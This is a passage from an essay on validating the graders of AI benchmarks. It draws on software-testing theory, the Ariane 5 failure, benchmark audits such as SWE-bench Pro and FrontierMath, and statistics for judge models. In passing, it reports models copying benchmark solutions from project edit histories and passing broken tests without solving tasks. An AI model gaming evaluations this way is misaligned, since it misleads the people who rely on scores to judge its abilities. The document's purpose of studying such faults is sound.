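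Under the axiom of antidecomposition, tests can be adequate for a whole program but not for a part of it. Weyuker's example is a program with a sorting routine that only ever receives data already in order, so even thorough tests of the program never require the routine to sort anything. The same can happen with a grader. Suppose a team thoroughly tests a mathematics benchmark with only whole-number answers and finds no mistakes. Another team then borrows its code for comparing two numbers and uses it in a benchmark with fractions, where the code has to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal. The first team's tests provide no evidence that it can.

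Harness code can contain assumptions of this kind. In lm-eval-harness, the task for BBQ, a social bias benchmark, had hard-coded answer positions. Code like this can work while the answers stay in the expected order. If someone reordered them, the code could credit a model with an answer it had not chosen, and the harness could still finish the run and print a score.

According to the axiom of anticomposition, tests can be adequate for each of two parts without being adequate for the program that combines them. Suppose an extraction program returns "none" when it finds no answer in a reply, and a judge then compares the extracted answer with the key. Separate tests confirm that each part works correctly. If the question is "Which of these drugs is safe during pregnancy?" and the correct answer is "none", a model that doesn't answer will get full marks even though both parts work as specified.

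*INFUSE Test Management* (Kaiser and Perry, 1988) gives a reason why parts of a program that were tested separately may still fail when combined. If the first part has ten possible paths and the second has twelve, the combination may have up to 120, and a set of tests large enough for each part will usually miss most of them.

Kaiser and Perry applied Weyuker's axioms to object-oriented programming, in which a new piece of code can inherit behaviour from an older one. They concluded that programmers must retest inherited code in most of the contexts where they reuse it, although they had expected inheritance to reduce the need for testing. In one of their examples, a program for managing windows has a function that clears the screen. A programmer builds a version for a particular computer, keeps that function unchanged, and adds another that puts a picture in the background. Calling the old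 function after the new one erases the picture.

An evaluator can cause the same problem by editing a prompt. Suppose a harness has worked well for years by taking the last number in each reply as the model's answer. A new user then asks models to end with their confidence as a percentage. The code now extracts that percentage and marks nearly every reply wrong, which the user would probably notice. If only some models followed the new instruction, only their scores would fall, and the error would be harder to spot.

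These axioms show that a good test record may not transfer, but Rosenblum (1997), in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software*, points out that they only assert that such cases exist, and so describe the worst case instead of the general one. He replaces them with a distinction between tests that are adequate for a component in general and tests that are adequate for one program that uses it. Tests of the second kind must cover each relevant category of input with examples that the program would send.

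Tests that are adequate for a component in general may not be adequate for a particular benchmark, and vice versa. In the number-comparison code, one test with 1/2 may be enough to cover the branch that handles fractions. But if a benchmark writes all its fractions in the typesetting language LaTeX, that test uses a format that never appears in the benchmark, and the code may still fail on the fractions that do. Conversely, a benchmark without fractions doesn't need any test of that branch, so tests that are adequate for it would be inadequate for the component in general.

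### A good record on Ariane 4

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. Its guidance system came from Ariane 4, with practically the same software. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the accident to code that had never failed this way on Ariane 4.

The code aligned the guidance system before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that they could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, a feature they had used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the feature, but according to the board, the engineers kept it so that the rockets would share software, presumably because they thought it unwise to change something that had worked well.

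The code converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value could not get that high in the first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The value exceeded the limit, the conversion failed, and the guidance computer shut down. A back-up computer had shut down a fraction of a second earlier because it ran the same software. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that did not exist.

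The successful Ariane 4 flights were not evidence against this fault. A flight on Ariane 4's path was as likely to succeed with the unprotected conversion as without it, so x and y are equal in the odds formula, and any number of successes leaves the odds unchanged. Whether the conversion was even a fault on Ariane 4 is debatable, because the assumption behind it was true there. The designers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload, after reasoning that these could not get too large or had a wide safety margin.

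The case should trouble anyone who relies on a component's record, because the engineers were generally careful. They tested the guidance units rigorously, in some respects beyond the conditions they expected on Ariane 5. But the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. They had also planned to include the real units in simulations of the complete flight, but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because they considered the units already qualified. The board thought their technical reasons were sound but saw a "definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. A simulation with the new flight path would have exposed the problem, and such simulations reproduced it after the accident.

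A new language model can make a grader fail without any change to the grader's code, as the new trajectory did with the guidance code. The GPQA pattern that missed bold letters would have worked for as long as models wrote their answers in plain text, and could then have started producing errors when models changed how they wrote. Such errors can be harder to notice than the explosion was, because a wrong score may look like any other score.

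### What carries over

Evaluators would gain little from sharing a grader if they had to validate it fully for every use. By the definition used here, each newly tested model or change of settings creates a new use. Rosenblum saw the same difficulty in software, where testing a component for each program that uses it takes more tests as the number of programs grows. Salaudeen and colleagues likewise consider it impractical to build a new evaluation for every claim.

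A strict demand for separate validation would also undermine validation within a single use. An evaluator who labels 200 outputs and applies the resulting error rates to 10,000 others is already using evidence about some outputs to draw conclusions about different ones. Without that inference, the evaluator would have to label all 10,000 and would no longer need the grader. Evaluators can often work out which findings will still hold in a new use from what each finding depends on.

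Findings about how fixed code handles particular inputs carry over best. If a test shows that version 3 of a comparison function accepts "$7.00" as equal to "$7", the function will do the same on any benchmark that uses version 3 with the same settings. Thorough general testing can therefore remove many faults for everyone who uses the code. Rosenblum cites experiments in which tests that covered most of a component's code were good at finding faults, whatever program the component was meant for. Findings about a judge model carry over less reliably, because the model may return a different verdict to the same request and its provider may update it.

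Known faults carry over to a grader's next use more reliably than a clean record does. If one team reports that a function rejects "$7.00", every other user learns of the fault, although it only affects benchmarks with prices. If the team finds no faults, other users learn only that the function works on the inputs the team tried. This is a good argument for sharing components, because each user benefits from the faults that others find and report.

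Some changes also do not affect the evidence that a grader is valid. Kaiser and Perry make an exception to their rule for additions that do not interact with the inherited code in either direction. Adding a chart of the final scores does not require validating the judge again, but rewriting the prompt given to the tested models does, because it changes the replies the judge receives.

Error rates carry over better when they describe a narrow kind of output. Suppose a judge rejects 95% of short wrong answers and 60% of long ones. If 10% of the wrong answers on the first benchmark are long, its overall specificity there is 0.915. If 70% are long on the second, its specificity falls to 0.705, even though its error rate on each kind of answer hasn't changed. A team that recorded only the average from the first benchmark would overestimate specificity on the second by 0.21. If the team had measured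 sensitivity and specificity for each kind, it could correct the scores for short and long answers separately on the second benchmark, then combine them, without any new labels.

That works only if length is what affects the judge. This may not hold, because Ding and colleagues compared sources of similar length and found that the entailment model's performance still differed greatly between datasets. A small set of labels from the new benchmark can show whether the old rates still hold, and partial pooling, a statistical method for combining evidence from several uses, can make the estimates from those labels more precise.

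Weyuker argued that testers should check a program against its whole specification, not only for the uses they expect, because features that nobody was expected to use tend to get used. In her example, the testers of a text formatter intended for secretaries check only lightly the features that secretaries would never use, and a manager then gives the formatter to programmers. She said that testers who have checked a program only for certain environments should add that limit to the specification and tell the program's users.

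Unlike a sorting routine, a grader for open questions can't be completely specified, because no one can list every form a correct answer might take. Its developers can still state the limits of what they checked, for example that they validated a judge only on English answers of under 300 words. Someone planning a new use can then compare the new outputs with those limits before running anything. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted such a statement made mandatory for critical equipment, and concluded that it would have revealed the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory.

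## Checking grading code and harnesses against known answers

Developers need known-answer checks if they want to state the limits of what they checked. These checks are independent because the correct verdicts don't come from the component under test. Some verdicts are easy to determine. For example, an empty file can't be a correct program. Other verdicts have to come from a person who works through the task or from a second, separately written program.

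Some tests seem independent of the grader but take their expected verdicts from it. For example, a programmer may run the grader once, save its verdicts, and check that later versions reproduce them. This catches accidental changes, but if the first version wrongly rejected "$7.00", the test will fail any later version that corrects the mistake. A test can also be independent of one component but not another. If its expected verdicts come from the benchmark's answer key, it can find faults in the code that compares answers, but not in the key.

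In software testing, a test oracle is the rule or program that decides whether a result is correct. Chen (2026) applies the term to the graders of AI evaluations in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* and observes that every test run uses the oracle without testing it.

### Outputs that must pass

The easiest known-answer check is to run the grader on the benchmark's own reference solutions, which ought to pass. This finds faults that make tasks impossible to pass. *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (Seefried, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports such a fault in QuanBench-117, a set of 117 tasks in programming quantum computers. Fifteen models had five attempts at each task, and 17 tasks went unsolved by all of them. Solving every other task would have given a score of 85.5%, and the two best models both scored 84.6%, so the results looked like a limit on what current models can do.

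The benchmark itself was at least partly responsible for the limit. On each of the 17 tasks, the most common error occurred when the benchmark's own reference or test code failed to load a software package. Running the reference solutions in the same environment should have exposed this before any model was tested. Seefried and colleagues add that some of the models' programs failed before reaching the faulty code, so the models would not necessarily have solved all 17 tasks in a working environment.

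Running a reference solution can't reveal that a grader is too strict if the grader's author wrote the tests around that solution. Seefried and colleagues found this problem in QuantumBenchEval, their own benchmark of 96 tasks. On its 17 graph-partitioning tasks, the grader required a value describing reproducibility, in a form that the prompts never specified. All 17 reference solutions passed, but only 1.2% of the outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did. After the researchers removed that requirement and rescored the same outputs, 92.9% passed, and the model moved from last to first among the five frontier models they tested. On another topic, the grader checked exact resource figures that the prompts had left out, and removing those checks raised the same model's pass rate from 0% to 94.1%.

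The original confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra on graph partitioning ran from 0.0% to 3.5%, and the corrected one runs from 80% to 100%. These intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for errors in the grader, so the original interval gave no sign of the grading error.

Rescoring also doesn't prove that the new passes are correct. Seefried and colleagues report that no output went from pass to fail, but removing a requirement could hardly make an output fail. The new passes are only as trustworthy as the remaining checks, and Seefried and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benchmark's checks are too permissive.

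Testers can check whether a grader is too strict by giving it correct outputs that differ from the reference in ways the task allows, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. It helps if the people who write these outputs have seen the task but not the reference solution or the tests, because they will then make different choices where the task leaves room.

### Outputs that must fail

Testers also need outputs they know are wrong, because correct outputs can't reveal a grader that passes wrong ones. Seefried and colleagues tried some on QuanBench's current grading code and found two ways for a bad program to pass. The test scripts for QuanBench-117 defined their tests inside classes, and the grading code loaded the classes without running the tests, so a deliberately wrong program passed. The grading code also loaded the reference solution into the same workspace before the model's program, so an empty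 program could pass a test by using the reference solution's function.

These faults had not been obvious from the results of fifteen models. Programs that crashed would still have failed, which may be why scores on QuanBench-117 ranged from 11.6% to 84.6% and looked like an ordinary spread of ability. The 17 blocked tasks did stand out, because it is odd for every model to fail the same task, but a wrong program that passes looks the same in the results as a correct one.

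Nobody knows how many of QuanBench's published passes are false, because no one kept an exact copy of the grading code that produced them. Seefried and colleagues confirmed at least one false pass, where Claude Opus 4.6 got credit for a circuit that was supposed to perform CNOT, a standard two-qubit operation, but did something else.

Testing a grader with empty programs and nonsense reveals only extreme leniency. One QuanBench task requires a quantum state that gives 011 half the time and 100 the other half when measured, with a minus sign between the two parts. Changing the minus to a plus produces a different state with the same frequencies, so a test that only counted readings would pass both. The benchmark's script includes a separate check that depends on the sign, but it was one of the tests that the grading code never ran. A tester can find out whether a grader catches such mistakes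 by running it on correct programs with one thing changed, or on wrong answers that models have given.

Chen found a more complicated fault while using τ-bench, a benchmark in which a model acts as an agent for a retailer or an airline. Another model plays the customer, and the agent handles requests by changing records in a database. The grader compares the final database with the one a reference solution would have produced and checks that the agent's replies contain certain text.

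To work out what the final database should be, the grader resets the database and runs the reference solution on it. The grader returns the correct verdict but leaves the reference solution's changes in place. τ-bench's own software doesn't read the database again, so its scores are correct. But Chen's harness scored each episode separately after it had ended, when the database still held those changes, so it compared the reference solution with itself. Weyuker's axiom of anticomposition allows for this kind of failure, in which tests of two separate parts miss a fault in their combination.

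One deliberately bad episode is enough to reveal the fault. If the agent changes nothing in the database and just says goodbye, the database check should fail, but in Chen's harness it passed. The fault was not apparent from the four agents' success rates, which ranged from 85.6% to 98.0% because the text check still worked and the fault did not affect episodes that ran out of steps.

Chen could not recreate the 4,320 recorded episodes because the models' provider offered no way to reproduce a model's output exactly, so Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database. All 33,402 responses from the database tools matched the originals, which is good evidence that the replay was faithful. The number of episodes that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

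The correction also changed the agents' ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 33.6 points and fell from first place to third, while Qwen3.7-Plus lost 24.5 and took the lead. The leader had no clear margin over the runner-up before or after the correction, but chance would not easily explain the corrected gap of 8.8 points between these two agents. The result covers only 30 tasks, and all four agents ran through one provider.

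### Planting faults to test the checks

A grader may pass a set of known-answer checks only because the checks are weak. Engineers can measure the checks' strength by fault injection, deliberately breaking the software to see whether the checks detect the faults. This addresses Mayo's requirement that a test be very likely to detect an error if there is one.

Chen used eight checks. Three are known-answer checks: the reference solution must pass, an agent that makes none of the necessary changes must fail, and an acceptable alternative spelling must pass. The other five concern the database and need no correct answer. For example, scoring an episode must leave the database unchanged, and scoring it twice must give the same verdict. Scoring twice can expose a fault here because the first scoring changes what the grader reads in the second.

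Chen then wrote 21 broken versions of the grader, covering seven kinds of fault, and tried each on three targets: τ-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks and an artificial set. In 57 of the 63 combinations, Chen could confirm that the broken version behaved differently from the sound one. The checks detected 54 of these and raised no false alarms on the repaired grader.

Each type of check caught faults that the other missed. The known-answer checks caught graders that passed everything or ignored the database, and the database checks caught a grader whose verdicts depended on the order of the episodes.

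All three misses involved the same broken version, which suppressed its internal errors. One of the eight checks tests whether the grader restores the database after an error. Because that version reported no error, the check counted as not applicable when it should have failed.

Under the odds formula, a clean result multiplies the odds that the grader is sound by 19 if a sound grader always passes the eight checks and a faulty one passes them in 3 cases out of 57. But a grader that suppresses its errors would pass every time, so a clean result is no evidence against that fault. Chen also invented all the planted faults, and real faults may be ones that nobody thought of planting. Chen warns that catching 54 out of 57 is not a detection rate for unknown faults.

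The method also requires access to the grader's workings. Chen couldn't run the known-answer checks on a second agent benchmark because software outside the benchmark couldn't reconstruct the correct final state. Benchmark developers could avoid this by letting testers run the grader on any output or final state they supply.

### Comparing two implementations

When known answers are scarce, testers can run two separately written graders on the same outputs and investigate every disagreement, a method called differential testing. Zhao and colleagues describe a fault in Hugging Face's Evaluate library that a user found this way. The library was meant to calculate intersection over union, a measure of how well a model outlines objects in an image. It is the area that the outline and the object share, divided by the total area that either covers. The code left wrongly included areas out of the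 total, so it calculated recall instead, which is the share of the object that the model had found.

Suppose an object covers 50 pixels, and a model marks those 50 and another 50 around them. The correct score is 50/100, or 0.5, but the faulty code would give 50/50, or 1.0. The code would produce believable scores for most images and never crash. The user noticed the fault after comparing the results with another implementation's.

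Testers should compare the graders' verdicts one output at a time, because two graders can have the same pass rate and still disagree on many outputs. For example, each might pass 700 outputs out of 1,000, including 50 that the other fails, which makes 100 disagreements. Differential testing doesn't show which grader is wrong when they disagree, and it misses any mistake they share, for instance because both programmers followed the same faulty specification.

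A larger difference can show up in the average scores. In lm-eval-harness, Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, when one program ran the model and 0.070 when another did. The same harness once gave Llama 3.1 8B nearly perfect scores on a group of summarisation tasks because of a bug in ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text. A user found the bug by comparing the scores with published results. Average scores can therefore expose a scoring fault if its effect is large enough and somebody has reason to expect a different score.

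Testers without a second implementation can still check that a score changes as it should when the output changes, which is called metamorphic testing. If a model marks an extra area outside the object, intersection over union should fall. This check would have exposed the faulty Hugging Face code, which would have given the same score. Testers can also check that changing a setting changes the scores. COMET, a tool for scoring translations, accepted a setting called "sparsemax" but silently used "softmax" instead in two of its models. Comparing scores under the two settings would probably have revealed this. However, metamorphic tests catch only faults that break the expected relation. A grader that gave every output half the correct score would pass a test that checked only whether the score fell.

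These examples come from a study of problems that users and developers of 57 harnesses reported on GitHub. Zhao and colleagues collected 19,638 reports and found that 16,560 were about running evaluations. They classified a sample by hand and used a language model for the rest, after checking that the causes it assigned matched the labels people had agreed on 89% of the time.

Algorithmic errors, in which the code runs but gives wrong results, made up 8.3% of the 16,560 reports. They were the most common cause among reports about the stage where a harness calculates scores, at 25.9%. Another 22.5% of reports about this stage concerned missing or inadequate data checks, which can also let a wrong score through.

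These percentages are shares of reported problems, so they don't show how often published scores are wrong. One bug may affect thousands of scores or none. Users can't report faults they don't notice, and popular projects attract more reports. The study shows that scoring errors occur regularly in widely used software, but they could be much more or less common than the reports suggest.

Most of the harnesses also lack features that would help users notice problems. Only 22.8% calculate the uncertainty in their scores, so users of the others can't easily tell whether a small change is due to chance. Only 8.8% can alert users when scores fall between runs. Neither feature would catch a fault present from the start, such as the hard-coded answer positions in the BBQ task.

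### Three widely used benchmarks

Experts can review the tasks and verdicts themselves, which is the only one of these methods that can find an unfair question or a wrong reference answer when every program agrees. It has led to major corrections of three well-known benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Time in use | How the faults came to light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 18 months | Engineers reviewed problems that one model often failed | At least 59.4% of 138 problems had serious faults |
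| SWE-bench Pro | At least 8 months | An automated filter flagged tasks, then AI agents and engineers reviewed them | About 30% of 731 tasks were broken |
| FrontierMath | About 19 months | An AI-assisted review flagged problems, then people reviewed them | 42% of 350 problems had errors |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Each task describes a problem from an open-source project, and the grader runs the project's tests on the model's solution. Some of these tests are meant to fail on the original code and pass once the problem is fixed, so every task came with two known-answer checks, one output the grader must fail and one it must pass. Three experts also independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems before OpenAI released the final 500 in August 2024.

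OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that the best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Either the models or the benchmark could have been responsible for the remaining failures, since both would produce the same plateau in scores. OpenAI therefore audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

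In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test checked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions, so a solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out, and 5.1% had other faults. The two built-in checks could not have found most of these faults, because the project's own solution used the expected names and included all the features.

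OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a strong model often failed them. This made them more likely to have unfair tests, so the figure of 59.4% does not apply to all 500. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The other 362 could contain faults too, particularly tests that are too lenient. Models pass lenient tests easily, so a sample of frequent failures would tend to leave out problems with such tests. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training, and it recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro.

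Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro was already replacing the older benchmark elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, adopted it for its public dashboard, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes it as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks in detail, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). The estimate of about 30% comes from these two results.

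The best score had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which looked like healthy progress, so this time there were no stalled scores to raise suspicion. Models could score above 70% with roughly 30% of the tasks broken because some broken tasks can still be passed. The engineers judged that the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was tests too weak to catch incomplete solutions. Models may also have passed some unfair tests without solving the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' edit histories.

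The estimate of 30% could be too low or too high. OpenAI's review teams did not examine the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, and those may contain more faults. But the engineers saw only flagged tasks, which may have inclined them to find faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes an audit of the whole set in which between 15% and 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. Without the tasks whose main fault was weak tests, OpenAI's two reviews give roughly 23% and 25%, which is fairly close to the audit's result.

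FrontierMath shows that expert review can also miss many errors. The benchmark, launched in November 2024 (Miller, 2026, *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*), contains very difficult mathematics problems and uses code to check a model's answer against the reference answer. Its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, had expert mathematicians review every problem. It also had a random subsample reviewed a second time and found errors in about one problem in 20.

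In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, far more than the earlier review had found, and that a thorough human review would follow. The corrected version came out on 12 June. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The random subsample used earlier should have been representative, so the earlier reviewers most likely overlooked many errors. Checking one of these problems properly can mean solving it, which may take a specialist hours or days.

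Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that fixing the errors raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly similar. Wrong reference answers can lower all the scores without changing their order much, so nineteen months of believable rankings were very weak evidence that the answers were right.

Language models share many of their errors, so AI-assisted review may be less independent than it looks. A reviewing model that flags problems where its own answer differs from the reference answer will tend to miss problems where it made the same mistake as the author. The corrections would then mostly help similar models, whose scores could end up too high. Human reviewers can reject a bad correction, but they won't find the errors the model missed unless they also examine a random sample of the problems it did not flag.

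## Checking judge models against human labels

Known-answer checks work for both code and judge models, but for judge models people have to supply the answers, because no program can settle whether a piece of medical advice, for example, deserves a pass. Evaluators ask people to label a sample of outputs and compare the judge's verdicts with those labels. The result depends on which outputs they sample, how carefully people label them and which statistic they use to summarize the comparison.

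### Collecting the labels

The validation study in *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) has most of the features that a sound one needs. The benchmark tests whether models refuse to help with scientific misconduct. Each of its 270 scenarios has four wordings, from blatant ("most overt") to well disguised ("most covert"), plus a benign version that a model should help with. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged whether each response complied or refused.

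To check the judge, the researchers sampled 200 responses for each version, balanced across tested models and kinds of misconduct. Three people independently labelled the responses using the judge's rubric, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

| Version | Judge agrees with majority | Kappa | All three people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 87.5% | 0.616 | 79.5% |
| Overt | 93.0% | 0.858 | 92.5% |
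| Covert | 77.7% | 0.545 | 77.2% |
| Most covert | 96.5% | 0.910 | 94.0% |
| Benign | 99.0% | 0.870 | 98.0% |
| All | 90.8% | 0.857 | 88.3% |

The judge agreed with the majority on 90.8% of responses overall, but differed on more than one in five responses to covert requests. The benchmark's main finding is that models failed to refuse 71.7% of the most covert requests, a wording on which the judge did well. The 45.4% refusal rate for covert requests is less certain. The three people also disagreed with each other most often on covert requests, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be cases with no clear answer.

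Sampling takes more care when the groups depend on the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge with s = 0.95 and c = 0.90 marks 10,000 answers, of which only 5% are correct. It passes 1,425 and rejects 8,575. A random sample of 200 would contain about ten correct answers, too few to estimate sensitivity well, so a team might label 100 passes and 100 rejections instead. About 67 of the passes and nearly all the rejections would be wrong answers. Counting these without weights gives a specificity of 0.60, because the sample contains far too many of the wrong answers that the judge passed. The team has to count each labelled pass as 14 answers and each labelled rejection as 86, which brings the estimate back to 0.90. The sensitivity estimate would still be rough, since a single correct answer among the labelled rejections would count as 86.

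Labellers should also not see the judge's verdict or know which model wrote the output, because either could sway them. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, using 478 pairs of sentences in which one was an edited version of the other. Three annotators labelled every pair without knowing which sentence was the edit or what any model had concluded about the pair. The researchers had decided in advance to drop any type of edit on which the annotators agreed less than 75% of the time.

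That rule exposed a gap in their instructions, which didn't settle whether an edit that only adds detail, such as a more precise name for something, changes what a sentence claims. In one batch of 46 length-changing edits, one annotator thought that 32 changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. The same annotator agreed well with the others on the main batch, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. A majority vote alone would have given every pair a label and hidden the problem. This is a good reason for someone to review disputed cases and settle them by a written rule, which testers call adjudication.

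Labelling mistakes distort a judge's measured sensitivity most when correct outputs are rare. Suppose the same judge is checked against a labeller who gets 5% of outputs wrong at random. If the tested model is right half the time, the judge's measured sensitivity is 0.91 instead of 0.95. If the model is right only 5% of the time, the measured sensitivity is 0.525, because half the outputs labelled correct are actually incorrect, and the judge is marked wrong for rejecting them. The majority of three such labellers would be wrong on only 0.7% of outputs, which would bring the measured sensitivity back up to 0.85. But that assumes their mistakes are independent. If a persuasive wrong answer fools all three labellers and the judge, the judge will look better than it is.

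### Agreement, kappa and correlation

Researchers often report only how frequently the judge agrees with the labels, which can make a useless judge look good. If 90% of outputs deserve a pass, a judge that passes everything agrees with the labels 90% of the time, although its specificity is zero. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the same formula as error consistency, (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), where expected is the agreement that chance would produce given how often the judge and the labellers each pass outputs.

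For the judge that passes everything, chance agreement is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90. Observed agreement is also 0.90, so kappa is 0.

Kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on the share of outputs that are correct. The same judge, with s = 0.95 and c = 0.90, has a kappa of 0.85 when half the outputs are correct and 0.45 when 5% are. Two studies of one judge can therefore report very different kappas and both be right. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on that share, and evaluators need both to correct a score. Meguimtsop and colleagues' audit reports agreement and kappa, but readers can't calculate either error rate from them.

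The largest comparison of judges so far shows that percent agreement and kappa can differ widely. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models, made by nine providers, on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons between two answers, labelled with experts' preferences. JudgeBench has 350 items labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer is designated as better. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at only 0.511, although it agreed with the human labels 84.9% of the time. All 21 judges had a gap of at least 33 points between the two statistics.

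Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap, can explain only part of it. They put chance agreement at about one third because a label can be "A", "B" or "tie", but at that rate, agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from the comparisons that people called ties, which their agreement figure leaves out. So anyone quoting "85% agreement with humans" should also say which items the figure covers.

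Correlation, another popular measure, doesn't detect whether a judge is consistently harsh or lenient. If a judge scores every answer 0.3 points lower than people do, its correlation with them is perfect. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, therefore tested 54 judge models in two ways. Three trained annotators and each judge compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and scored each one as wrong, partly right or right. Thirty-six judges reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Only 27 of them also agreed with individual annotators about as closely as the annotators agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.801).

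### Judges that change places

A judge that does well in one such study can do badly in another. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, had the highest kappa of the 27 judges that passed both of Han and colleagues' tests. In Norman and colleagues' study, it came last of 21 on JudgeBench, with a kappa of 0.271. Han and colleagues gave judges a reference answer to compare with, whereas JudgeBench includes difficult mathematics and coding problems, which a judge may have to solve to know which answer is right.

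Judges' rankings also changed between benchmarks within Norman and colleagues' study. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a fall of 15 places according to the paper's table, although its abstract gives the largest shift as 14. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the three highest kappas on all three benchmarks. Some of these changes mean little, because the 21 judges' kappas on MT-Bench all lie between 0.376 and 0.511. The average gap between neighbours is less than 0.01, so a slightly different sample of comparisons could reorder many of them. Llama's fall is harder to dismiss, because its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.283 and the leader's was 0.875.

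Norman and colleagues also measured how consistently each judge repeated its own verdicts. Of the 16 judges they tested this way, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 out of 1. They then showed it each pair of answers in both orders, so the answer in first position should have won half the time. The first position's share of wins was 19 points away from half. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for repeatability, and its first-position share was 12.5 points away from half. A team that checked only repeatability would have rated Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the best judges available. No other judge combined repeatability above 0.95 with a position bias above ten points.

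The study found little sign of length bias. In all 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011. Judges that reward length may therefore be rarer than they were in 2023, when researchers reported much larger effects. However, Norman and colleagues used a single prompt for comparing pairs, and they warn against assuming that the result holds for other prompts or tasks.

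They recommend validating a judge on at least two benchmarks, one labelled for preference and one for correctness. This would have revealed Llama's weakness. A team still needs labels on the outputs it plans to score, since those may resemble neither benchmark.

### How certain a corrected score is

With good estimates of s and c, an evaluator can correct a judge's score by the Rogan–Gladen formula. If a judge with s = 0.90 and c = 0.80 passes 60% of a model's outputs, the estimate of the true rate t is:

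t = (observed + c − 1) / (s + c − 1) = (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.571

The corrected score is less certain than the original, because s and c are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, where p is the observed score, n is the number of outputs the judge scored, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and incorrect outputs that people labelled:

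variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)²·c(1 − c)/m₀ + t²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

The first term in the brackets is the ordinary sampling error in the judge's score. The other two come from the uncertainty in c and s. The division at the end magnifies all three, and it does so more when the judge is poor. If the judge scored 1,000 outputs and people labelled 100 of each kind, the 95% intervals are:

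| Score | Interval |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.570 to 0.630 |
| Corrected, if s and c were known exactly | 0.528 to 0.615 |
| Corrected, with s and c estimated from 200 labels | 0.491 to 0.652 |

The corrected interval is more than two and a half times as wide as the uncorrected one. Running the judge on more outputs helps only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of human labels. Going from 1,000 outputs to a million would reduce the corrected score's margin of error from 8.1 points to 6.8.

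Lee and colleagues also show how to get more from a fixed number of labels. They first label a few correct and a few incorrect outputs to see which of the judge's two error rates contributes more uncertainty, then use most of the remaining labels to measure that rate. If the judge often passes wrong answers and the model being tested has a low score, they label mostly incorrect outputs.

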